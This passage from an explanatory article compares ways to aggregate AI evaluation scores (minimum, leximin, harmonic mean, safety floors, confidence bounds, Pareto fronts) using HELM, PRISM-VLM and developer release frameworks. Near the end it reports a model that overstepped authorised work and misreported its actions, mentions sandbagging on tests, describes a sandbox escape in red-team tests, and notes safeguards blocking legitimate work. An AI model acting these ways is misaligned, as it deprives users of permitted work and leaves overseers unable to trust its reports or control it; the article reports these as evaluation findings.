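which for three components is simply $w_3 + w_2/2$. It equals 1 when all the weight is on the lowest score, 0 when all of it is on the highest, and 0.5 for the mean.

If a model's highest score gets a weight of 1/6, its middle score 1/3 and its lowest 1/2, then $\rho$ is about 0.67, and B scores 0.727, C 0.707, D 0.662 and A 0.653. Safety gets half the weight for A, and correctness gets half for D. Each result is also the lowest average the model could get from these three weights, whichever component each is assigned to.

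Similarly, the minimum is the lowest weighted average a model can get under any weights, since the worst case puts all the weight on its lowest score. This is a reason to use the minimum when the evaluator doesn't know which component will matter and wants a guarantee. But comparing the minimums of A and D sets A's average for a user who cares only about safety against D's average for a user who cares only about correctness, and no single user has both sets of weights.

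Gilda and Gilda object to averaging by default, and ask evaluators to choose and declare a value of $\rho$. They don't claim that everyone should use the minimum. Readers also need the weights, because different weights can have the same $\rho$. The mean, which uses equal weights, has a $\rho$ of 0.5, as do the median and the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores. A wins by the mean and the median, while D wins by the midpoint with 0.765.

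An easy choice is to report a single number that blends the mean with the minimum. In the example, A's lead on the mean is so small that B overtakes it once the minimum has a little over 1% of the weight.

### Breaking ties with leximin

Two models can tie on the minimum even when one is plainly better. Suppose a model F scores 0.88 on correctness, 0.90 on instruction-following and 0.72 on safety. F dominates B, but both have a minimum of 0.72. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest if those are also equal, and so on. F's second-lowest score is 0.88 and B's is 0.73, so F ranks higher. Leximin always ranks a model above any model it dominates.

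Exact ties are common when scores are coarse, such as ratings from 1 to 5 on a few prompts. Ties are rare when scores are averaged over hundreds of responses. Leximin then behaves just like the minimum, so a lead of 0.001 on the lowest score outweighs any lead on the others.

Treating minimums within 0.02 of each other as tied may not produce a ranking, because model A can tie with B and B with C without A tying with C. Ties between incomparable models have the same problem. Rounding all scores to fixed steps before comparing them avoids this, though two nearly equal scores can still round to different values.

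### Mean and minimum on two HELM leaderboards

Gilda and Gilda ranked the models on two HELM leaderboards by mean score and by lowest score to test how much the choice matters. On HELM Lite v1.13.0, which has 54 models and ten scenarios (HELM's name for its tests), the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.89, but their top fives had no model in common. One model moved 21 places between them.

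The formula for the correlation shows how both can be true. If model $i$ moves $d_i$ places and there are $n$ models without ties, then

$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

With 54 models, a correlation of 0.89 means the squared differences in rank sum to about 2,900. The sum would be the same if every model had moved about seven places, which is enough to replace the whole top five.

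In HELM Capabilities v1.0.0, which has 22 models and five scenarios, the correlation was slightly lower, at 0.87, yet the two top fives shared four models. The correlation over a whole leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to whether two rules agree about the best models.

The clearest case on HELM Capabilities is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranks 5th by mean score but 12th by minimum score. It scored 0.28 on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level mathematics problems. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) gives the model's overall mean as 0.653, so its average on the other four scenarios was about 0.75.

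### When one failure voids another

Whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet should rank 12th depends on how the components relate. Gilda and Gilda recommend using the minimum when components are serial, meaning that failure on one undermines the value of another. For example, a false statement is still false if it is coherent, and advice on committing a crime is still unsafe if it is helpful. When components are parallel, meaning that their failures are independent, as with a model's performance in English and in Spanish, they recommend a probabilistic combination that gives credit for each component.

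By this rule, the minimum isn't a good summary score for either HELM leaderboard. A model's failure on an Olympiad problem doesn't make its answer to a legal question worse, and it doesn't affect someone who never needs Olympiad mathematics. The minimum suits the four-model example better, because an unsafe response is of little use even if it is correct.

Part of the argument for the minimum comes from logic. A t-norm is a rule for combining degrees of truth between 0 and 1 in the way that "and" combines true and false. The minimum is the only continuous t-norm for which combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged, so repeating the same evidence has no effect. This is an advantage over a weighted average, which counts a duplicated component twice. However, every t-norm leaves a value unchanged when it is combined with a perfect 1. Accepting that condition means accepting that an excellent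 score on one component can't make up for a poor score on another, which is the point in dispute.

The minimum can also overstate performance when components are serial, meaning that a response must succeed on all of them at once. The lowest pass rate is only an upper limit on the share of responses that do. If B's three scores were pass rates and its failures were independent, 0.74 × 0.73 × 0.72 = 39% of its responses would pass everything, compared with a minimum of 72%. The same calculation gives 36% for C, 35% for D and 33% for A. Ranking by this product gives the same order as ranking by the geometric mean, because the product is the cube of the geometric mean.

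Gilda and Gilda also propose capping each score according to the type of evidence behind it. The cap is 0.70 for ratings by a judge model or crowd workers, 0.85 for structured rubrics and automatic metrics, 0.95 for controlled human evaluation, and 1 for a mathematical proof. Such caps can hide real differences. If a judge model rated instruction-following and programs checked the rest, B and C would both have a minimum of 0.70, although B dominates C. The proposal treats doubt about a test as if it were a limit on how well a model did on it. On HELM, the caps would lower some high scores but leave the minimums unchanged.

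Their position paper has no large-scale validation, as they acknowledge. They also anticipate the objection that a model which excels on nine components out of ten would get no credit for them. They reply that the evaluator can choose a less pessimistic $\rho$, but that in safety-critical uses overestimating a model does more harm than underestimating it. This supports using the minimum for decisions about safety, but not for a general leaderboard.

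### A ranking by one hard test

According to Gilda and Gilda, using the minimum score favors models that don't collapse where evaluation is hardest. They also observe that the lowest score is consistently on a subtask where even the best models have room to improve. But if nearly all models score lowest on the same test, ranking them by their minimum score amounts to ranking them by that test.

This seems to have happened on HELM Lite. Gilda and Gilda name Omni-MATH as a weak point on both leaderboards, but HELM Lite doesn't include it. It is missing from the scenarios described in *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) and from the file list that Stanford NLP (2024) published for a later release. The other low score Gilda and Gilda report for HELM Lite is 0.26 on WMT-14, a translation test. Top models scored between 0.86 and 0.97 on the tests of elementary science, school mathematics,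 competition mathematics and medicine.

The translation score is BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, rather than a share of correct answers. A good translation can use different words, so even strong systems score far below 1. If models are ranked by their lowest unscaled score, a model with 0.26 on translation and 0.50 on every other test would rank above one with 0.25 on translation and 0.95 on the others. The top five by minimum are then probably the five with the highest BLEU-4 scores. Liang and colleagues advised readers to treat the translation results in their first release cautiously. In that release, GPT-4 led the overall ranking and Palmyra X V3 led on translation.

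The comparison also averages raw scores, which HELM Lite's official ranking does not do. Liang and colleagues considered it dubious to average different metrics, so the official ranking uses the mean win rate, which is how often a model beats another model on a scenario, averaged over the scenarios. The two top-five lists, which have no models in common, therefore show the difference between two rules applied to raw scores, neither of which is the official one.

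HELM Capabilities has more comparable components, and Xu and colleagues rank its models by the mean. All five scores run from 0 to 1, but equal scores don't mean equal ability. Random guessing would score about 0.25 on GPQA, a reasoning test with four-option questions, and almost 0 on Omni-MATH, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Judge models score Omni-MATH and one other scenario, although Gilda and Gilda count only one such scenario. Xu and colleagues replaced Omni-MATH's original judging prompt after a human check showed that judges made mistakes with long, incorrect solutions.

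The low Omni-MATH score reflects a real weakness in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues found the result surprising, but it agrees with the original Omni-MATH paper. The score also has a large effect on the model's mean. If the model had scored 0.46, the weakest-link score that Gilda and Gilda quote for Omni-MATH, its mean would have been 0.689, higher than the 0.679 of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which came first.

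An evaluator can check for this problem by counting how often each component is the lowest. If the same component is lowest for nearly every model, the minimum adds almost nothing to that component's own column. Rescaling the components can help, but the choice of scale can also determine which model has the highest minimum. On the distance-to-target scale used earlier, D has the highest minimum at 0.25, and B has only 0.07.

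### Noise lowers the minimum

Even on a good scale, the measured minimum tends to be too low. Each component score has some random error because it depends on which prompts were used. These errors partly cancel out in an average, but the minimum is the lowest score, which is often the one that random error lowered most.

Suppose a model's true score is 0.72 on every component, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.02. This is about what 500 prompts give for a pass rate of 0.72. If $c_K$ is the average size of the largest of $K$ standard normal values, then

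$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_k \hat{s}_k\right] = 0.72 - 0.02\,c_K.$$

For three components, $c_K$ is 0.846, so the expected minimum is 0.703. For ten, $c_K$ is 1.539 and the expected minimum is 0.689. The bias is much larger if the evaluator divides the same 500 prompts among the components, because each score is then computed from fewer prompts.

| Components | Expected minimum, 500 prompts for each | Expected minimum, 500 prompts in total |
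|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.703 | 0.691 |
| 5 | 0.697 | 0.668 |
| 10 | 0.689 | 0.623 |
| 20 | 0.683 | 0.553 |

Splitting one component into several lowers the expected minimum even if the model is equally good at every part. The same model can therefore look much worse when scored on twenty categories than on three, so minimums from evaluations with different numbers of components aren't comparable.

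The bias also works against balanced models. Compare the model above with one whose true scores are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.71. The second model has the lower true minimum, but its weakest component is so far below the others that it almost always measures lowest. Its expected minimum is therefore 0.71, higher than the balanced model's 0.703. In the running example, the bias affects B and C but hardly affects A.

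Errors on different components are often correlated, because an unusually hard set of prompts can lower all the scores. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the bias for three components from 0.017 to 0.012.

One remedy is to use half of the prompts to find the weakest component and the other half to estimate its score. This removes the bias from picking the unluckiest result. The estimate can still be too high if the component chosen from the first half isn't actually the weakest, and halving the prompts raises the standard error from 0.02 to about 0.028. For a model like A, whose weakest component is obvious, splitting the prompts isn't worth the loss of precision.

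### The harmonic mean as a middle course

*PRISM-VLM* (Park and Kim, 2026) uses the harmonic mean so that strong scores still count but don't hide weak ones. The benchmark compares 42 small or inexpensive models that answer questions about images. It has 6,238 items and seven components: accuracy, instruction-following, resistance to hallucination, answering several questions at once, keeping a correct answer under pressure, counting, and telling a true caption from a slightly altered one.

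They compared the ranking by harmonic mean with rankings by other rules. Its Spearman correlation was 0.97 with the ranking by ordinary mean, 0.99 with the ranking by geometric mean and 0.95 with the ranking by minimum. Gemini 3 Flash came first under all four rules. The same four models took the top four places under the three means, but under the minimum GPT-5 mini rose to third and Qwen3-VL-8B fell out of the top five. Despite these high correlations, individual models shifted by up to ten places between the ordinary and harmonic means.

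Park and Kim justify the harmonic mean mainly by saying that it adds the most information beyond plain accuracy. Across the models, it correlates with accuracy at 0.79, compared with 0.84 for the geometric mean and 0.87 for the ordinary mean. This is a weak reason, since adding random noise to the scores would also lower the correlation. The better argument is that some of these failures can make a model unusable, so a low score should reduce the overall score more than a high score can raise it.

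How much more depends on the model. Park and Kim define the effective weight of component $a$ as its share of the harmonic mean's sensitivity to small changes:

$$w_a = \frac{1/s_a^2}{\sum_b 1/s_b^2}.$$

Each of the seven components has a nominal weight of 0.14. On average, the effective weight is 0.29 for answering several questions at once and 0.26 for keeping an answer under pressure. If a model has one very low score, almost all the effective weight can fall on that component. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.078 for keeping its answer under pressure and between 0.374 and 0.839 on everything else. Its ordinary mean is 0.553, but its harmonic mean is 0.305. About 90% of the effective weight is on keeping its answer under pressure, so the harmonic mean depends mostly on that score.

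The minimum also depends on how hard each component's test is. Answering several questions at once is the lowest component for 26 of the 42 models, partly because Park and Kim give credit for an item only if the model answers all three to five questions correctly. This component has a correlation of 0.95 with plain accuracy, so for many models the minimum is largely accuracy measured on a stricter scale. The harmonic mean is less sensitive to this scoring choice. Giving partial credit instead produced a harmonic-mean ranking with a correlation of 0.98 with the original.

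The definition of the component matters more for Claude Haiku 4.5. Park and Kim test whether a model keeps a correct answer through three turns of pressure. The first turn asks it to reconsider, the second expresses doubt, and only the third suggests a specific wrong answer. The test ends when the model first changes its answer. On 69% of the items, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so before the third turn, when it had not yet seen a suggested wrong answer. Calling its score of 0.078 a measure of sycophancy would therefore be misleading.

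If only the items where the model adopted the suggested answer count as failures, its score rises to 0.776. This is an upper limit because it includes credit for items on which the model never saw the suggestion. On the items that reached the third turn, the model resisted only 28.6% of the time. Using the upper limit instead of the original score would double the model's harmonic mean to 0.61, and its weakest component would become answering several questions at once, at 0.374. Changing one definition can therefore change both the lowest score and which component is weakest.

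### Naming the component

Three models in PRISM-VLM show what a minimum leaves out when it appears on its own.

| Model | Mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum | Weakest component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.627 | 0.569 | 0.324 | Several questions at once |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.635 | 0.570 | 0.314 | Keeping an answer under pressure |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.624 | 0.576 | 0.357 | Keeping an answer under pressure |

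Park and Kim found no statistically significant difference between the harmonic means of these models, and the minimums are also close. But Qwen3-VL-2B scored 0.890 for keeping its answer under pressure, more than twice the score of either other model. A company would have good reason to choose it if users often challenge correct answers. GPT-4.1 mini would be better for users who ask several questions in one message, since it scored 0.507 on that component, compared with 0.324 for Qwen3-VL-2B. Park and Kim therefore treat the seven separate scores as their main result.

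A report that gives a model's minimum score should also name the component it comes from. In the four-model example, the weakest component is safety for A (0.42) and B (0.72), and correctness for C (0.70) and D (0.60). Readers can then see that A needs work on safety and D on correctness, and can ignore a weakness that doesn't matter for their use. When the lowest scores are close, the report should name more than one component. B scores 0.73 on instruction following, only 0.01 above its safety score, and 500 prompts are too few to tell which is really weaker.

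## Setting floors that no other component can offset

A company may refuse to use a model below a certain level of safety, however well it does elsewhere. A floor puts this refusal into the comparison. The evaluator names the components that need a minimum, discards every model that falls short on any of them, and ranks the rest by some other summary. With floors $f_k$ on a set $F$ of named components, the models that pass are

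$$S = \{X : s_k(X) \ge f_k \text{ for all } k \in F\}.$$

Suppose the four-model example has one floor, 0.70 on safety. A real product would probably need a much higher floor, since 0.70 allows three unsafe responses in ten. A has the highest mean of the four but fails with 0.42, and no gain in correctness could make it pass. D passes with 0.93, and B and C pass narrowly. Of these three, B has the highest mean, followed by D and then C.

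### Floors and strict priority

Strict priority, or lexicographic order, goes further than a floor. The evaluator ranks the components by importance, compares two models on the first, and moves to the next only if they tie. With safety first, the order is D, B, C, A. A new model G that scores 0.932 on safety and 0.10 on both other components would beat D, because it leads on safety by 0.002, or one response in 500. The evaluator would never compare the two on correctness, where G trails by 0.50. Under the floor, both models pass, and D wins on the mean by 0.717 to 0.377.

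A floor in effect gives strict priority to whether a model passes or fails on a component. A model that passes ranks above any that fails, whatever their other scores. All the models that pass tie on this test, so their other scores still matter.

Strict priority, like leximin, rarely goes beyond the first comparison when the scores are averages over 500 prompts, because such averages rarely tie. It makes more sense for single responses marked 0 or 1 for correctness, as in the work of Jang and colleagues, because two answers often tie and the next component then decides.

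A floor can also exclude every model, whereas strict priority always selects one. A safety floor of 0.95, for example, would exclude all four models. That is inconvenient for someone who has to pick one of them, but a developer with a single candidate needs a rule that can reject it.

### Showing that a model passes

B's safety score of 0.72 comes from 500 prompts, and another 500 would give a slightly different number. A cautious evaluator can require the lower end of the plausible range to reach the floor. For a measured pass rate $\hat p$ on $n$ prompts, the one-sided 95% lower bound is approximately

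$$L = \hat p - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

B's lower bound is 0.72 − 1.645 × 0.0201 = 0.687, which is too low to show that B passes. C's lower bound is 0.677 and D's is 0.911. Only D qualifies under this rule, so the choice switches from B to D even though no score has changed.

More prompts would narrow the range. At a measured rate of 0.72, the lower bound reaches 0.70 with about 1,360 prompts. C's measured rate is only half as far above the floor, so C would need about 5,570. If B's true rate is 0.72, a test with 1,360 prompts will measure a lower rate about half the time, and B will fail. B would need about 3,100 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing.

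The formula stops working when failures are very rare. With no failures, it gives a lower bound of 1 for any number of prompts. The exact calculation is simple in that case, because a model with a true pass rate of $f$ passes all $n$ prompts with probability $f^n$. If a model passes every prompt, its pass rate is therefore above $f$, at 95% confidence, once $f^n$ is 0.05 or less. This takes 299 prompts for a floor of 0.99 and 2,995 for a floor of 0.999.

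### Who has to prove what

An evaluator who requires the lower bound to reach the floor puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under the opposite rule, only the upper bound has to reach the floor, so a model passes unless the test shows that it falls short. Requiring the measured rate itself to reach the floor is stricter than the second rule but more lenient than the first. The table gives the chance of passing a floor of 0.70 on 500 prompts.

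| True pass rate | Measured rate must reach 0.70 | Lower bound must reach 0.70 | Upper bound must reach 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 18% | under 1% | 76% |
| 0.72 | 85% | 26% | over 99% |
| 0.75 | over 99% | 81% | over 99% |

Under the lower-bound rule, a model with a true rate of 0.68 almost never passes, but three out of four models with a true rate of 0.72 fail. People then wait longer for a model that was good enough, or the developer pays for more testing. Under the upper-bound rule, most models at 0.68 pass, and people end up using models that fall below the floor.

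The rules also give developers different incentives for how much to test. A larger test helps a developer who has to prove that a model is safe. If critics have to prove that it is dangerous, the developer benefits from a small test, since a measured rate of 0.60 on 50 prompts has an upper bound of 0.71 and would pass.

A drawback of the lower bound is that it depends on the number of prompts as well as the score, so a model that scores 0.73 on 500 prompts fails while one that scores 0.72 on 1,400 passes. Reporting the score and the bound separately lets readers see whether a model failed because its score was too low or because it was tested on too few prompts.

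Choosing 95% also implies a judgment about how much more harmful it is to release a bad model than to hold back a good one. If the evaluator knows nothing about B beyond its test result, the chance that B's true rate is at least 0.70 is about 84%, or odds of roughly 5 to 1. Releasing B then has the lower expected harm if a bad release is less than about five times as harmful as holding back a good model. Requiring 95% means requiring odds of 19 to 1, which fits a case where a bad release is 19 times as harmful. This calculation treats every rate below the floor as equally harmful, although 0.69 would do much less harm than 0.50.

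When there are several floors, a model must pass the test for each one. A model whose true rate is below one of the floors still has at most about a 5% chance of passing them all, because it would have to pass the test for that floor. But adding floors makes a model that is above all of them more likely to fail. A model with a true rate of 0.75 on each of three components, each with a floor of 0.70, passes all three tests only 53% of the time if the errors are independent.

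### Release decisions by category

AI developers use separate limits of this kind when they decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below in every category.

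The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) sets the model's overall risk level to the highest level it received in any category. GPT-4o was borderline medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories, so its overall risk was medium. Averaging would have put it closer to low. Because a higher level is worse here, this rule is the same as reporting the weakest component.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four levels with two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It dropped "low" and "medium" because they had not affected how OpenAI operated. A model that crosses a High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that crosses a Critical threshold also needs them during development. Capabilities Reports replaced the old scorecard, and OpenAI's *Updating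 our Preparedness Framework* adds separate Safeguards Reports on whether the protections work. Persuasion, the category that had made GPT-4o a medium risk, is no longer tracked.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, based on its cybersecurity capabilities alone. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a high-level goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, and concluded that stronger safeguards had reduced the risk enough to go ahead.

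A month earlier, OpenAI's preliminary tests had not established that Astra was at the Critical level, but the company announced that it "cannot rule out" the possibility and slowed the release. Such caution can also disrupt users' work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may flag legitimate work as misuse, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and that a flagged task stops altogether when a customer uses the model through the API.

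Anthropic (2026) also judges each danger separately in its summary of the Claude Opus 5.5 system card. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 covers significant help for people with basic technical training in making known weapons, and CB-2 covers the development of new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as past CB-1 and applies matching safeguards, but concludes that the model falls short of CB-2 because it struggled to generate new ideas and made scientific errors. The model scored 55.8% on a test of real engineering problems, well below the 85% Anthropic would expect from a model able to replace its research staff, but this shortfall does not relax the safeguards on weapons.

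A single score would hide some differences between models. On Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scores 169.12. Yet Anthropic considers Sonnet 5.5 much less able than Opus 5.5 to help develop new weapons, and releases it with narrower biology safeguards.

The case closest to a quality floor is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in September. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks but didn't reliably stay within the work users had authorised or tell them accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar"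 on these points. The gain in persistence did not make up for the failures. The news reports give no scores or cut-off, so the bar may have been a number fixed in advance or a judgment made after the tests.

### Ceilings that trigger safeguards

The capability thresholds are only loosely comparable to a floor on safety scores. They are ceilings, because they measure what a model could help someone do, and a high result is worrying. Crossing one doesn't rule out release, as in Astra's case, but the developer has to meet certain requirements first.

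The actual floor applies to the safeguards. For each one, OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a measure of how well it works and a threshold it must reach. In tests designed to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement gives no minimum refusal rate, so outsiders can't check whether Astra passed.

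Tests against a ceiling also tend to underestimate a model, because testers may fail to bring out everything it can do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on capability. A result just under a ceiling is therefore weak evidence that the model is below it. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes its CB-1 threshold, so it treats its strongest models as if they do.

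Applying these thresholds also takes more judgment than applying a pass rate of 0.70, and that judgment has no simple standard error. OpenAI combines test results with "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Anthropic's conclusion on CB-2 rests heavily on experts who probed the model. In an independent review of the same decision for Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out that it depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work.

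### Penalising regressions

A developer replacing an existing model may also want to know whether any component has become worse. Wang (2025), in *Robust Metric Aggregation for Foundation Models*, proposes a score that starts with a geometric or harmonic mean and subtracts a penalty for every component that has fallen below a baseline. A separate alarm flags any component under a fixed limit.

One simple version, with baseline scores $b_k$ and a penalty rate $\lambda$, is

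$$R(X) = M_0(s(X)) - \lambda \sum_k \max(0,\; b_k - s_k(X)),$$

where $M_0$ is the geometric mean. Suppose B is the current model, $\lambda$ is 1 and the alarm for safety is at 0.70. A has a geometric mean of 0.693 and loses 0.30 on safety, so its score is 0.393 and it sets off the alarm. D loses 0.14 on correctness and 0.11 on instruction-following, which leaves it with 0.452. B has nothing to lose against itself and keeps its 0.730.

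If D is the current model instead, D keeps its score of 0.702 and B's drops to 0.520, so the current model wins in both cases. B would replace D only if $\lambda$ were below about 0.13. Favoring the current model is reasonable when people have built their work around it and a loss would disrupt that work, but it makes the score unsuitable for a leaderboard, where no model is the natural baseline.

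A floor removes a model with a low component, while the alarm only marks the component and leaves the decision to whoever reads the score. Someone who sorts a table by the composite and ignores the alarms can still choose a model that should have failed.

### Objections to floors

Any floor is arbitrary, but weights are no less so. With a safety floor of 0.70, a model scoring 0.699 fails and one scoring 0.701 passes, although no user could tell them apart. OpenAI called its first thresholds speculative, and it has since reworded the Critical level for cybersecurity from exploiting flaws "across all software projects" to doing so in "many" hardened critical systems. The evaluator can show how much the choice of floor matters. If models that clear the safety floor are ranked by their mean, A wins with any floor up to 0.42, B wins from there up to 0.72, and D wins up to 0.93. Someone deciding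 between floors of 0.50 and 0.70 would choose B either way. A floor that comes from outside the table, such as the failure rate of the system now in use, is easier to defend than a round number.

A floor also gives no credit for exceeding it. D's safety pass rate is 21 points higher than B's, but both count equally as passing. The second step can restore some of that credit if the evaluator ranks the passing models by the mean of all three components, which still includes safety. B then leads D by only 0.013, compared with 0.125 if the ranking uses only correctness and instruction-following. Including safety in the ranking suits an evaluator who values it beyond the minimum, while leaving it out suits one for whom 0.70 is enough.

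A pass mark gives developers an incentive to score just over it. They can train on material that resembles the test, or keep submitting new versions until one passes by chance. If ten versions have true scores exactly at the floor and each is tested on a fresh set of 500 prompts, the chance that at least one passes the lower-bound rule is about 40%, compared with about 5% for a single version. Keeping the prompts secret and retesting the winner on new ones helps with both problems. A ceiling creates an incentive to score low instead. A model might do worse in a test than in real use, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI responds by finding a test method that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper bound.

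A floor works only if someone enforces it. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that the framework requests evaluations but does not require them, and lets the chief executive decide whether they take place. It also counts 21 of the 24 risk categories in an MIT repository as lower priorities for evaluation under the framework. The framework itself lets OpenAI's leadership reject its safety advisers' recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. It also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

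## Finding the models that no other model beats on every component

An evaluator who hasn't chosen weights or floors can still narrow a list of models to those on the Pareto front. Whether a model is on the front depends only on how the models rank on each component, so the components don't need a common scale.

### Striking out dominated models

The evaluator compares every pair of models on every component, which means 6 pairs for four models and 595 pairs for 35. It removes any model that another one dominates. The order of the comparisons doesn't affect the result. If X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, then X also dominates Z, so Z is removed even if Y was removed first.

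It is worth recording which model dominates each rejected one, and by how much. The margin by which $Y$ beats $X$ is its smallest lead on any component:

$$\delta(Y, X) = \min_k \left[ s_k(Y) - s_k(X) \right].$$

A positive margin means that $Y$ scores higher than $X$ on everything. A negative one means that $X$ is ahead somewhere, so $Y$ doesn't dominate it. Unlike membership of the front, the margin does require a common scale. For the four models and model E from earlier, which scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.42, the record looks like this:

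| Model | Dominated by | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | |
| B | none | |
| C | B | 0.01 (B) |
| D | none | |
| E | A, B, C, D | 0.50 (D) |

C misses the Pareto front by 0.01, while E misses it by half the scale. If C's instruction-following score rose by slightly more than 0.01, C would return to the front, even though it would still trail B by 0.04 on correctness.

### Ordinary and strict dominance

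A dominates E, but A's margin is zero because both score 0.42 on safety. A doesn't strictly dominate E, since strict dominance requires a higher score on every component. E still comes off the list because B, C and D each beat it on all three components.

The ordinary and strict fronts can differ when models tie. Model F from the discussion of leximin dominates B, but not strictly, because they tie on safety. With F added to the table, the ordinary front is A, D and F, and the strict front also includes B. The strict front always contains the ordinary front, and it contains every model if each one has a perfect score on at least one component.

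*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) uses the strict version. Shan and colleagues argue that a user who cares only about the tied component has no performance reason to reject either model, and could choose by price or availability. But this user would lose no performance by choosing F, which is also better on everything else. If price matters, the evaluator can add it as a component, and a cheaper B would then be on the ordinary front too. Shan and colleagues also have a technical reason for using the strict version. Their method is guaranteed to stop only if the gap is positive, and a tie can make the gap zero.

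If one model beats another on every component, it also beats it on any subset of them, so adding a component can never remove a model from the strict front. A developer who keeps adding components will therefore never lose a place on the front, and will gain one as soon as their model leads on any component.

### Why the front grows with the number of components

If scores on different components are independent, one model beats another on all $d$ of them with probability $1/2^d$, which is one in four for two components and one in 1,024 for ten. Dominance therefore becomes rare as components are added.

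The expected size of the front follows from sorting the models by one component, from best to worst. A model can't be dominated by anything below it in this order. The $i$-th model is therefore on the front exactly when none of the $i-1$ models above it dominates it on the other $d-1$ components. Because the components are independent, the $i$-th model is no more or less likely than the others in the top $i$ to be on their front for those remaining components. If $F_d(n)$ is the expected front size for $n$ models, this probability is $F_{d-1}(i)/i$, and adding it up over all the models gives

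$$F_d(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{F_{d-1}(i)}{i}, \qquad F_1(n) = 1.$$

With two components, the sum is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$, or about 3.6 for 20 models. With three, it is $1/1 + 1.5/2 + 1.83/3 + \dots + 3.60/20$, or about 7.3.

| Components | Expected front, 20 models | Expected front, 35 models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 14.2 | 21.5 |
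| 10 | 19.7 | 34.1 |

With ten independent components, then, the procedure would usually remove at most one of 20 models.

The same sum applies when models come out one at a time. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) proves that the expected number of points that no earlier point dominates is the sum of $F_d(i)/i$, which is the expected front size with one more component. If developers release 20 models in turn and score them on two independent components, an average of about 7.3 models will be on the front on the day of release, and their launch announcements could truthfully say so. Only about 3.6 will still be on the front after the last release.

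Fronts are larger still when components trade off against each other. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) studies points drawn uniformly from a region where the components can't add up to more than 1. With two components, the number of points that no earlier point dominates grows like the square root of the number of points drawn, much faster than the powers of a logarithm seen with independent components. For 20 models drawn this way, the final front has about 7.0 members on average, compared with 3.6 when the components are independent.

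### Finding a front from people's votes

In an arena, a user sends a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Operators usually combine these votes into one ranking. Shan and colleagues instead group the votes by kind of task, such as code or creative writing, and look for the strict front, treating each kind of task as a component.

They start with a separate win rate for each component. If $p_{ij}^{(k)}$ is the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ on component $k$, and there are $n$ models, the win rate is the average over all opponents:

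$$b_{ik} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij}^{(k)}.$$

The method estimates model $i$'s win rate by repeatedly pairing the model with a random opponent and counting the wins. The theory assumes a Bradley-Terry model, in which each model has a hidden score on each component and its chance of winning rises with the difference between its score and its opponent's. A higher hidden score then always means a higher win rate, so the win rates have the same Pareto front as the hidden scores, and the method never has to estimate the scores.

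The method collects votes in phases and computes a gap for every model it hasn't yet decided on. For a model that appears to be dominated, the gap is the largest margin by which another undecided model beats it. For one that appears to be on the front, the gap depends both on how clear it is that no rival dominates the model and on whether the method still needs the model to eliminate another. In the four-model example, C is 0.04 short of matching B on correctness, but B's gap is only 0.01. If the method set B aside before deciding on C, no remaining model would dominate C, and the method would wrongly place C on the front.

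If any gap exceeds the phase's threshold, the method either adds the model with the largest gap to the front or eliminates it, then recalculates the gaps for the rest. If no gap is large enough, it starts another phase with half the threshold and slightly more than four times as many votes per model and component. Eliminated models still serve as opponents, so the meaning of a win rate doesn't change. When only one undecided model is left, the method adds it to the front and stops.

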